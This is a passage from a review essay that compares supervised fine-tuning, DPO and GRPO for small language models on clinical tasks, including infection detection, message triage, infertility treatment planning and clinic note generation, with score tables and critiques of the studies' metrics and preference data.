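Savage and colleagues measured what preference pairs add to SFT, a question Sun's study left open. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four clinical tasks, scoring each model unadapted, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. DPO clearly improved the models' answers to exam questions and their choice of who should reply to a patient's message. It did not improve detection of urinary tract infections, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score.

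### Where the preferred and rejected answers came from

For the infection task, GPT-4 wrote 400 short cases with urinary symptoms and white cells in the urine, and 400 with white cells alone. Three physicians corrected the cases and made them more varied. The clinical reasoning questions came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write its own diagnosis or treatment. In the summarization task, the model condensed a synthetic hospital discharge note into two or three sentences for an internist. The triage task used real patient messages from Stanford's clinics. The model had to decide whether each message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

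| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection or not | 300 | 200 | Physicians' diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Clinical reasoning | 4,095 | 410 | Exam answer key | A random wrong option from the same question |
| Summarization | 4,500 | 300 | Summary by GPT-4 | Summary by Llama 2 7B |
| Message triage | 1,300 | 200 | One physician's label | The other label |

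SFT and DPO used the same preferred answers, and DPO added the rejected ones. Physicians checked the infection cases, labelled messages and graded exam answers, but none read two plausible replies and chose the better one, so very little of this data was expert preference in the usual sense. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. A physician co-author labelled 2,400 messages, and the team dropped 600 that were ambiguous or needed no reply. Physicians would probably disagree most about the ambiguous ones, so the test was easier than a real clinic's inbox.

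### Scores before and after training

| Task and measure | Llama, unadapted | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Mistral, unadapted | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection or not (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
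| Urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The step from SFT to DPO brought a statistically significant gain for both models on clinical reasoning, summaries and the choice of who should reply. On urgency, only Llama gained. (For Mistral's choice of who should reply after SFT, the paper gives 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another. The more detailed figures in the preprint fit 0.52.)

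The exam result is the most reliable of these. At least two physicians graded every answer, they agreed 97.2% of the time, and DPO added seven or eight percentage points. The gains in summarization are small, at 0.13 and 0.10 on a five-point scale, and hard to interpret. GPT-4 graded the summaries after DPO had trained the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama 2, so a higher score could mean a more useful summary or just one that resembles GPT-4's own.

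F1 is misleading for the urgency task. The study's preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also reports sensitivity, the share of urgent messages that the model marked urgent, and specificity, the share of non-urgent messages that it left unmarked.

| Model | Urgent: sensitivity | Urgent: specificity | Needs a physician: sensitivity | Needs a physician: specificity |
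|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unadapted | 89% | 70% | 30% | 99% |
| Llama, SFT | 76% | 69% | 34% | 99% |
| Llama, DPO | 63% | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| Mistral, unadapted | 63% | 85% | 20% | 94% |
| Mistral, SFT | 64% | 83% | 25% | 95% |
| Mistral, DPO | 76% | 78% | 64% | 89% |

Llama caught 89% of urgent messages before training and only 63% after DPO, yet its F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.91. A model that catches 63% of urgent messages can't have an F1 above 0.77 for finding them, even with no false alarms. The published F1 scores fit these figures if they measure how well the models identified non-urgent messages, and if slightly under a fifth of the test messages were urgent. In that case, the test set had about 36 urgent messages, and Llama went from missing about four to missing about 13. It also raised far fewer false alarms, but few clinics would accept that trade. Mistral's F1 fell slightly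 with DPO, while the share of urgent messages it caught rose from 64% to 76%.

DPO helped much more with choosing who should reply. The unadapted Llama forwarded only 30% of the messages that needed a physician, and after DPO it forwarded 80%. But it also sent physicians 16% of the messages that a medical assistant could have handled, up from 1%.

### Do the rejected answers explain the gains?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple "word-association" reasoning, which is enough when a task has a clear written criterion. They think DPO helps with harder tasks because the contrast between good and bad answers lets the model recognize more complex patterns. This could explain their scores, but they didn't test it. Every DPO model had more training than the SFT model it started from. To separate the effect of the rejected answers, they could have continued SFT for the same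 number of steps, or paired the preferred answers with wrong answers taken from unrelated questions.

On the tasks with two labels, the rejected answer adds no information, because if "physician" is the right label for a message, "medical assistant" must be wrong. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, studied a two-label task outside medicine. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to judge whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each version once and don't treat the differences as significant. Accuracy depended more on whether they retrained all the weights or only a low-rank adapter than on whether they added DPO.

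This matches the infection result, but not the large gain in choosing who should reply. A likelier reason for that gain is that SFT had barely changed either model on this task. DPO then trained the models on the same labels again, using a loss that gives more weight to pairs they still order wrongly. Feng and Yang had 283,000 training examples, enough for SFT to learn most of the information in the labels, whereas the triage models had 1,300.

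Another experiment casts doubt on how much the content of the rejected answers matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, kept the preferred answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, which changed the results very little. Better preferred answers improved the results consistently. They also derive the model that DPO would reach under ideal conditions:

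π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) × π_ref(y | x).

Here π_w is how often an answer y appears among the preferred answers to question x, and π_l is how often it appears among the rejected ones. Training makes an answer more likely if π_w exceeds π_l. Replacing one kind of bad answer with another mostly changes the ratio π_w/π_l for answers that were already rare among the preferred ones. By this reasoning, DPO needs rejected answers that differ from the preferred ones, but a carefully chosen wrong diagnosis may improve the model little more than a random one. In the summarization task, DPO favours any feature that distinguishes GPT-4's summaries from Llama 2's, whether that is clinical judgment or sentence length.

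The division into simple and complex tasks also has exceptions. The preprint included a fifth task, which the journal version left out. The models had to use three laboratory values to distinguish three causes of low blood sodium, in 1,200 cases with otherwise identical text. The task follows clear numerical criteria, yet SFT left Llama's F1 at 0.18 and lowered Mistral's from 0.18 to 0.16. DPO raised Llama's to 0.27, though not significantly, and did not change Mistral's. If F1 here is an average over the three diagnoses, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score about 0.17.

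The dental study by Chuang and colleagues is an exception in the other direction, because SFT was not enough for a task where it should have been. The task, finding allergies and diagnoses in a note, is close to what Savage and colleagues call "word or entity association". SFT made the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, extract too much. The model found 90% of the true items, up from 76%, but only 62% of its extractions were correct, down from 80%. DPO on pairs built from such mistakes raised the share of correct extractions to 95%, while the model still found 79% of the true items.

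These results suggest that preference pairs can help when SFT leaves errors that the pairs address, which is a more practical rule than the one about complexity. On the infection task, SFT reached an F1 of 0.97 or 0.98, so DPO had almost no errors left to correct.

### What better prompts and larger models might have done

Savage and colleagues didn't compare training with prompting, and they don't describe trying to find good prompts for the unadapted models. Llama's 7% on the exam questions may therefore reflect a poorly suited prompt as well as weak medical knowledge. Savage and colleagues expect the same trend in models with more than ten billion weights but didn't test any. They used GPT-4 to write cases, produce summaries and grade them, but didn't include it in the comparison.

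An earlier study with the same lead author gives a rough idea of what was missing. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, also used MedQA questions without the options, but only ones about diagnosis. GPT-3.5 answered 31% correctly with a plain prompt and 46% with two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. That 15-point gain is about twice what DPO added for Llama and Mistral. GPT-4 scored between 72% and 78% across five prompts, roughly double the best DPO score in the later study. The questions and models differ, so these results don't directly compare prompting with DPO, but they show how much an unadapted model's score can depend on its prompt.

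More medical detail in the prompt didn't always help. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to list possible diagnoses and narrow them down, as physicians do, its accuracy dropped to 38%.

### The same training on different base models

Chuang and colleagues show that the results of one procedure can vary widely. They applied DPO only to the five models that had reached an F1 of about 0.6 after SFT.

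| Model | Own optimized prompts | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.429 | 0.666 | 0.714 |

OLMo started as the weakest model and improved the most, though Qwen2.5-14B remained the strongest. But starting scores did not reliably predict the effect of training. Gemma and Llama started with almost the same score, then Llama improved to 0.806 while Gemma's performance collapsed. After DPO, 91% of what Gemma extracted was correct, but it found only about 60 of the 6,013 items in the test notes. It had probably learned to avoid wrong extractions by extracting almost nothing. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports experiments that confirm the related risk that both answers in a preference pair lose probability to other answers.

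The comparison started from optimized prompts, so the study also shows what training can add to good prompting. SFT and DPO together raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.29 for the four models that didn't collapse. With SFT alone, both Qwen models did worse than they had with the prompts.

A very small model may have too little medical knowledge for preference training to draw out. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.1 billion weights from scratch, fine-tuned it on medical exam questions and then applied DPO. They took the preferred and rejected answers from the exams' answer keys. DPO widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers from 0.104 to 0.540, so on average a right answer went from being about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to about 1.7 times. Yet average accuracy over four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

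The gap can grow this much without changing accuracy because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Suppose a model gets one question right with a gap of 0.3 and another wrong with a gap of −0.1. If training raises only the first gap, to 1.2, the average gap grows from 0.1 to 0.55, but the model still gets one of the two right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and supplied little new knowledge, which agrees with Lambert's view of light training as elicitation. Their model's MedQA accuracy rose from 26.6% to 28.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Savage's models, some 70 to 80 times larger, gained seven or eight points from DPO on their open-ended version of the exam.

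### Clinician-reviewed dialogues and GPT-4.1

At larger sizes, the base model may already do the task well enough that a small training set adds little. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, studied chatbots that question patients before they see a doctor. They had language models write about 3,000 of these dialogues, which clinicians reviewed. They then trained the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the dialogues, using SFT with low-rank adapters and no preference pairs.

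The researchers tested the models on 520 profiles of patients with 26 diseases. OpenAI's o3-mini generated the profiles, and clinicians reviewed them. A chatbot asked five multiple-choice questions, and a simulated patient answered them. A language model then counted how many pieces of information matched a list of important signs that clinicians had compiled for the disease. A weighted version of this score counted the most important signs double. Another model read the dialogue and suggested diagnoses. The table gives scores without the new training.

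| Who asked the questions | Matching items | Weighted score | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.82 | 8.12 | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Human clinicians | 4.35 | 7.29 | 68.2% | 80.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 4.19 | 7.22 | 65.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.74 | 6.51 | 58.5% | 76.5% |

After SFT, all three Qwen models improved on most measures. The 7B and 32B models matched or passed GPT-4.1, and the 32B model gained the most. The 72B model listed the correct diagnosis slightly less often than before. Seo and colleagues suggest that 3,000 dialogues were too few to train the largest model fully. It's also possible that this model already asked better questions than those in some of the training dialogues. Seo and colleagues didn't vary the number of dialogues, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

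The scoring may also favour models that learn to offer long lists of relevant symptoms. When a patient chooses "shortness of breath" from a list of five symptoms, the other four count as symptoms the patient doesn't have, so one question can earn several points. This could be why GPT-4.1 and every other proprietary model in the test outscored the clinicians. More information didn't reliably lead to better diagnoses. In one case, asking a sixth question, about the severity of the pain, changed a correct diagnosis of acute kidney injury to an incorrect one of kidney stones.

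Seo and colleagues show that a few thousand reviewed examples can bring a small model up to the level of a much more expensive one on a narrow task. That could be very useful to a hospital that needs to run its model locally for privacy. But they didn't give GPT-4.1 the clinicians' lists or sample dialogues in its prompt, so it had no help equivalent to the small model's training. GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025, and the models Savage and colleagues trained are older. These comparisons don't show whether a fine-tuned small model would match a current frontier model, with or without a good prompt.

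## Infertility treatment: higher accuracy scores, lower ratings from doctors

Savage and colleagues mostly checked their models against an answer key. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, did the same with a model that plans infertility treatment, but they also asked doctors which answers they preferred. The GRPO version matched the hospital's records slightly more often than the SFT version it started from. But doctors who read the answers without knowing their source preferred the SFT version's answers about twice as often.

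The researchers call the combination of higher accuracy scores and lower ratings from doctors an "alignment paradox". Their data fit the less surprising explanation that GRPO training rewarded the model for four entries on a form, while the doctors also judged the reasoning written alongside them.

### Five decisions and an explanation

The team used 8,201 records, dated 2020 to 2022, from West China Second University Hospital in Chengdu. The model makes five decisions for each patient based on nine items, including age, weight, ultrasound findings, medical history and the levels of two hormones that help doctors predict how the ovaries will respond.

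| Decision | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Infertility type | Primary (no earlier pregnancy), secondary, or other |
| Initial diagnosis | The likely causes, in free text |
| Treatment strategy | One of 11 procedures |
| Stimulation protocol | One of 12 drug schedules for bringing several eggs to maturity |
| Starting dose | The first dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates the ovaries |

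The 11 procedures fall into three groups. In standard in vitro fertilization (IVF), laboratory staff put eggs and sperm together in a dish. In intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), they inject a single sperm into each egg, often because the man's sperm are few or weak. Preimplantation genetic testing checks embryos for genetic faults before transfer to the uterus. Standard IVF accounts for 59.6% of the records and standard ICSI for 11.6%, while some procedures appear in fewer than 1%.

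The model also has to explain its diagnosis, treatment, protocol and dose. Writing thousands of explanations by hand would have cost too much, so two expert physicians prepared them for six sample cases, and a language model wrote the rest using those six as examples. The companion study *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026) had tested this method by having DeepSeek-R1 justify the recorded decision for each patient from the patient's data. Two reproductive physicians rated the logic of 200 explanations at 4.56 out of 5 when the model was given the six crafted examples, 4.31 when it was given five randomly chosen short ones, and 4.18 when it was given none. GPT-4o applied the same criteria and gave all three sets almost exactly 4.

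In one case from the companion study, a correct plan came with a wrong explanation. Both partners carried the same disease-causing gene variant, and the record called for embryo testing. Without the crafted examples, DeepSeek-R1 justified the testing correctly but added that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's sperm were normal. The test requires ICSI, to keep stray DNA out of the sample.

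### How the four versions differed

Liu and colleagues started with OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, and fine-tuned it on 80% of the records and their generated explanations. The other three versions build on this SFT model.

For DPO and GRPO, the team assembled a smaller set of 1,678 cases. It included 50 cases of two rare or difficult procedures, 628 from categories that the SFT model often confused, and 700 in which the model had made at least one mistake. In the remaining 300, the model had chosen both the recorded treatment and protocol.

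In each preference pair, the preferred answer was the hospital's record with its explanation, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's. No doctor compared the two. In those 300 pairs, DPO therefore trained the model away from an answer with the right treatment and protocol. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced a similar scheme, which needs only example answers. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that as the model's answers approach the examples, the difference that drives training disappears and training becomes unstable. The SFT model had already trained on its records ten times, so the two answers in many pairs may have differed little.

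GRPO used no rejected answers. The researchers scored each answer that the model generated with

reward = 0.2 × type + 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × protocol + 0.2 × dose.

The dose term is 1 if the dose is within 25 international units (IU) of the recorded dose, 0.5 if it is within 50 IU, and 0 otherwise. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong protocol and a dose 40 IU too high gets 0.2 for the type, 0.3 for the treatment, 0 for the protocol and 0.1 for the dose, a total of 0.6. The initial diagnosis and the explanation don't affect the reward, so two answers with the same four entries get the same reward even if one gives a sound reason for ICSI and the other misreads the sperm count.

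The in-context version was the SFT model with two blocks of guidance in its prompt. The team had adapted this guidance from physicians' flowcharts for choosing a treatment and a protocol. The prompt told the model to use the guidance only if it was unsure of its answer.

### Agreement with the hospital's records

| Measure | SFT | In-context | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
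| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Stimulation protocol | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Diagnosis at least partly correct | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average dose error (IU) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

GRPO's average accuracy was 0.45 percentage points higher than SFT's. The published percentages imply a test set of 821 patients, so GRPO chose the recorded treatment for 22 more patients than SFT did and the recorded protocol for 11 fewer, a net gain of 11 decisions out of about 2,460. Liu and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, and such a small gain could easily be chance. They also ran the SFT model on both the training and test sets to collect answers for the smaller set, and don't say whether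 they kept test patients out of it. If the smaller set includes test patients, the DPO and GRPO scores are too high.

Most of the gain in treatment accuracy came from standard IVF, the most common procedure. GRPO recognized 91.7% of these cases, up from 86.5%, but only 54.2% of standard ICSI cases, down from 63.5%. The researchers emphasize its progress on rare procedures, such as a 20.9-point rise in F1 for embryo testing for single-gene disorders, where it got ten of 16 patients right instead of seven. The 25 extra training cases of combined IVF and ICSI didn't help. SFT recognized one of the 16 such cases in the test set, and GRPO recognized none.

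None of the versions learned much about choosing a protocol. The SFT model's macro-F1, which gives each protocol equal weight however rare it is, was 7.75%. If one protocol made up 64% of the cases, a model that always chose it would match the SFT model's accuracy and have a macro-F1 of about 6.5%.

The guidance in the prompt mostly hurt the model's performance. It raised treatment accuracy by one point but cut macro-F1 from 49.2% to 33.3%, so the model got worse at recognizing the less common procedures. However, this result doesn't show the effect of prompting alone, because the model had eight billion weights, had trained on prompts without guidance, and had to judge its own uncertainty, which the models in Alkaeed's study did poorly. Nobody gave the flowcharts to the original OpenBioLLM or to a large general model.

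### Why DPO damaged the diagnosis

DPO cut the share of diagnoses that were at least partly correct by more than half, but it barely changed the infertility type or the dose. Liu and colleagues blame the length of the answers, which contain a few important words among a large amount of shared text.

*TAB-PO* (2026) explains how this can happen. Where two answers begin with the same words, those words cancel out in the DPO loss. After the first difference, every token counts, whether it names a disease or joins two clauses, so much of the training can go into the wording of the explanation.

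The way the team built its pairs probably made this worse. If the record lists "tubal blockage, low ovarian reserve" and the SFT model wrote "blocked fallopian tubes", the model's diagnosis is incomplete but not wrong, yet DPO still trains the model to avoid that answer. The SFT model named at least one correct diagnosis for 87% of the test patients, so most of the rejected answers probably contained one too. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes a remedy for tool-using agents, which is to drop any pair in which the rejected action was correct.

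Similar answers also make it more likely that both answers in a pair lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. When they trained Llama 3 8B, the model underlying OpenBioLLM, to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. They predict which pairs will cause this with a similarity score,

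CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score means a more similar pair and a larger expected fall in the preferred answer's probability. In their experiments, removing the pairs with high scores worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Liu and colleagues could apply the same filter to their 1,678 pairs.

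All of these explanations are open to doubt because the DPO training was very light, at about 170 updates with a learning rate one hundredth of that used for SFT. It would be odd for so little training to make the model lose half of its correct diagnoses and leave everything else almost intact. The diagnosis was also the only free-text entry, and another language model marked it. If DPO changed where or how the model wrote its diagnosis, the marking model may have missed correct ones. Reading 20 of the failed diagnoses would probably show whether this happened, but the paper includes no examples.

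DPO doesn't always fail on structured clinical output, since it improved four of the five models in the dental study by Chuang and colleagues.

### What the doctors preferred

Doctors with experience in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They scored the SFT and GRPO answers from 1 to 5 and picked the best option among those two answers and the plan in the patient's record.

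| Measure | SFT | GRPO | Recorded plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | – |
| Clinical reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | – |
| Feasibility of the plan | 4.21 | 4.09 | – |
| Hallucination | 18.6% | 15.0% | – |

SFT's advantages in reasoning and feasibility are statistically significant but small, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.22 and 0.25. If the differences followed a bell curve, SFT would score higher in about 60% of cases. Ratings for diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. GRPO's explanations contained irrelevant or invented information less often, though the researchers report no test of that difference.

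The gap in first choices is much larger than the gap in ratings. This can happen when people have to choose one answer, because an answer that is slightly better in most cases is chosen most of the time. The paper doesn't report how many doctors took part or how often they agreed, so it's hard to tell whether the preference was widely shared or came from one or two strict reviewers.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that both models outperformed human practitioners, which goes too far because they don't make clear whether the recorded plan came with an explanation as full as the models'. If it didn't, the doctors may have marked it down for being brief, and could have guessed which answer was the recorded plan.

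### Is it a paradox?

The accuracy scores measured how closely a model's answers matched the recorded plans, which the doctors chose least often. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect the same doctors to rate a model higher when its answers move closer to those plans.

The automatic scores and the doctors' ratings also conflict less than the averages suggest. The doctors rated the feasibility of the whole plan, including the protocol and the dose, and SFT had the best automatic scores for both of these. GRPO did better on the choice of procedure, which is only one part of a feasible plan.

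The gap in reasoning follows from how the models were trained. The SFT model was trained on more than 6,000 explanations modelled on those of two expert physicians. GRPO then changed the model without rewarding such explanations, as Liu and colleagues point out. The doctors may have been responding to a familiar style as well as to better logic. They did not rate the DPO or in-context versions, so their preferences apply to one SFT model and one GRPO model, not to preference training in general.

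Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference in a study of radiology reports, *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*. They first trained small models with SFT on disease labels alone, and their Llama model stopped giving reasons and only listed diseases. Training with GRPO, which rewarded correct labels and the inclusion of some reasoning, partly restored the explanations. Two radiologists compared 50 pairs blind. One preferred GRPO's reasoning in 30 cases and SFT's in 17, while the other preferred GRPO's in 18 and SFT's in 11. When the researchers instead trained the SFT model on a small set of worked explanations, it reasoned better than the GRPO version. Together, the two studies suggest that good explanations in the training examples matter more than which algorithm is used last.

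A broader reward can also close the gap. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for laying out its reasoning and referring back to it in the conclusion, as well as for the right answer. On one set of exam questions, the model linked findings from the case to its conclusions 5.36 times per answer, compared with 1.51 under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 49.9%. Language models counted the links, so this doesn't show that doctors would notice an improvement. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a reward that covered communication, safety and management as well as diagnosis. Clinicians preferred the trained model to its base model in 87.6% of 97 cases.

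### Past decisions or doctors' preferences?

Agreement with past decisions is easy to measure across thousands of patients. It is a good measure for choices with a clear medical reason, such as testing embryos when both parents carry the same genetic disease, but a poor one for stimulation protocols, because several may be valid for one patient and the choice depends partly on the physician's habits. For these protocols, a reward based on past decisions penalizes reasonable alternatives.

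A model trained on one institution's records and labels may also perform poorly on another's. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read chest X-rays and found that GRPO raised its score on images from Stanford by 23% but lowered it by 19% on images from the US National Institutes of Health. Liu's model has been tested only on patients from the hospital that supplied its training records.

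Doctors' preferences reflect things the records leave out, such as whether a plan is practical and whether its reasons make sense. But in this study the doctors preferred the model that more often included irrelevant or invented information. A convincing explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) examined two reasoning models of similar size to Liu's and found signs that they produced their long explanations after they had already reached an answer. If the language model that wrote the explanations used to train Liu's model already knew the recorded decision, as it did in the companion study, then Liu's model learned from explanations of the same kind.

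Neither target measures what happened to the patients. A hospital could track pregnancies, births and cases of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a dangerous overreaction to fertility drugs. But it would only know how each patient did on the treatment they received, not how they would have done on a different plan the model might have suggested.

A developer could therefore score a model like this one against guidelines on clear-cut decisions, and accept any protocol or dose that a panel of doctors considers reasonable. Blinded preferences would then be most useful for comparing explanations, after reviewers have ruled out any answer containing an invented fact about the patient.

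## Hospital-run models for records that must stay on site

Many hospitals won't send patients' records to an outside company, but they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Privacy alone doesn't justify fine-tuning, though developers often give it as a reason, because a hospital can also prompt a local model. However, a model small enough for a hospital's own servers usually writes worse than the largest commercial ones, and training may close the gap. Training improved small models in three studies, which used clinic notes, intensive care notes and dental records, but only the dental study compared training with carefully optimized prompts.

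### The stages of LLaMA-Clinic

*Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaMA-Clinic, which was built from LLaMA-2, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. LLaMA-Clinic reads the transcript of an outpatient visit and writes two sections of the note. The "Subjective" section covers the patient's complaint and history, and the "Assessment and Plan" section lists each problem with the doctor's reasoning and the next steps.

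The physicians on the team first agreed on a format, because the notes in the public dataset varied too much to serve as examples. The team put this format and a sample note into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote the reference notes used to train a small model. The physicians' knowledge therefore reached the small model through both prompting and training.

Training had four stages, all with low-rank adapters:

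1. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The team tried whole summaries (1.2 billion tokens) and only the section on the hospital stay (0.2 billion).
2. SFT used half of 1,358 dialogues, with Gemini's notes as the example answers. Medically trained writers had made up 67 of these dialogues, and Gemini had generated the rest from sample notes.
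3. A first round of preference training used the other half, again with Gemini's notes as the preferred answers.
4. A second used physicians' choices between LLaMA-Clinic's own notes.

The team tracked the first three stages with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a note shares with a reference note, here Gemini's. These are the scores for the version that went on to the fourth stage and for the same chat model without continued pretraining.

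| Model | Subjective | Assessment and Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, prompted but untrained | 0.359 | 0.454 |
| After continued pretraining | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| After SFT | 0.348 | 0.306 |
| After preference training on Gemini's notes | 0.488 | 0.518 |
| SFT only, no continued pretraining | 0.287 | 0.330 |
| SFT and preference training, no continued pretraining | 0.478 | 0.489 |

Continued pretraining taught the model the style of discharge summaries but made it worse at following instructions and more prone to inventing details. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reversed much of this decline. But after both stages, the model's notes were still less like Gemini's than those the original model wrote from a prompt with one sample note. The trained model outperformed the prompted original only after preference training, by 0.064 on the harder section.

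Part of the later gain also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1.0, preference training added 0.140 to the SFT model's score for "Subjective" and 0.213 to its score for "Assessment and Plan". At 0.6, it added only 0.096 and 0.059, because the SFT model did much better at the lower setting. Changing the temperature requires no training, so a developer should try that first.

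### DistillDirect

DistillDirect, Wang and colleagues' method for the third stage, changes where the rejected answers come from. In the earlier method they built on, several other models write answers and GPT-4 ranks them. If the model in training would hardly ever have written the rejected answers, learning to avoid them does little to correct its own mistakes.

In DistillDirect, the model in training writes a note for each dialogue. That note becomes the rejected answer, and Gemini's note becomes the preferred one. After one pass of DPO, the improved model writes new notes for the next round. Suppose a doctor raises a patient's lisinopril to 40 mg during the visit, and the model's note adds a blood test that nobody mentioned. The first round trains the model not to add the test. If the model stops adding it, the rejected note in the second round will contain whatever the model still gets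 wrong, perhaps a long-winded assessment.

With this method, only the rejected note in each pair stays close to the model's own writing, because the preferred note still comes from Gemini. Liu and colleagues built their preference pairs for infertility in much the same way, but didn't replace the rejected answers with new ones as the model improved. Both methods depend on the model's own answer being the worse of the two. Wang and colleagues checked this by reading samples in every round.

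The training was sensitive to its settings. When the team made three passes over the data in each round instead of one, one version's score for "Subjective" reached 0.542 in the second round and fell to 0.297 in the third. When the team used a learning rate ten times lower, the scores hardly improved. It settled on three rounds of one pass each.

### What the physicians chose and how they rated the notes

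For the fourth stage, the model wrote three versions of each section for 147 dialogues. Three internists picked the best and worst versions and corrected small errors in the best one. They then did a second round with new notes. If one physician judged each section, each round produced 294 preference pairs, for a total of 588. These pairs are preference data in the usual sense, which Savage and Liu's studies mostly lacked. Collecting them took more time than any other stage.

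Gemini could not have replaced the internists. When the researchers tested whether it could predict which of three notes a physician had preferred, it was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Other physicians then rated notes for 40 new dialogues without knowing who or what had written them. LLaMA-Clinic wrote one note for each section, Gemini another, and the three internists the third. For readiness, a 3 meant that the note needed some edits and a 5 that it needed none. The paper's scores and costs changed between versions:

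| | Earlier version | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness of "Assessment and Plan", LLaMA-Clinic | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Readiness of "Assessment and Plan", physicians | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Cost of a million notes, LLaMA-Clinic | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of a million notes, Gemini 1.0 Pro | $3,500 | $3,000 |

The earlier version's summary gives ratings of 4.2 and 4.1, while its main text gives 4.1 and 4.0. The researchers ran no significance tests on the ratings, and the results in either version are best read as a tie.

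In the earlier version, Gemini had the highest average on all three criteria (readiness, completeness and accuracy). It needed only a prompt with the physicians' format and an example. A hospital allowed to use such a service would have had little reason to train LLaMA-2, at least for note quality.

Although LLaMA-Clinic tied with physicians, its notes were slightly less accurate than theirs in the earlier version. The instructions allowed raters to prefer a note that needed few edits even if it had a minor error. In daily work, a doctor may skim a note that looks finished and miss the error. However, one physician checked the imperfect notes for possible harm and found none in LLaMA-Clinic's.

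No one rated notes from the untrained LLaMA-2 or from the model before the fourth stage, so the study can't show how much of the 4.2 rating came from the internists' choices. However, two of the three internists noticed fewer invented details after the first round.

### What the savings leave out

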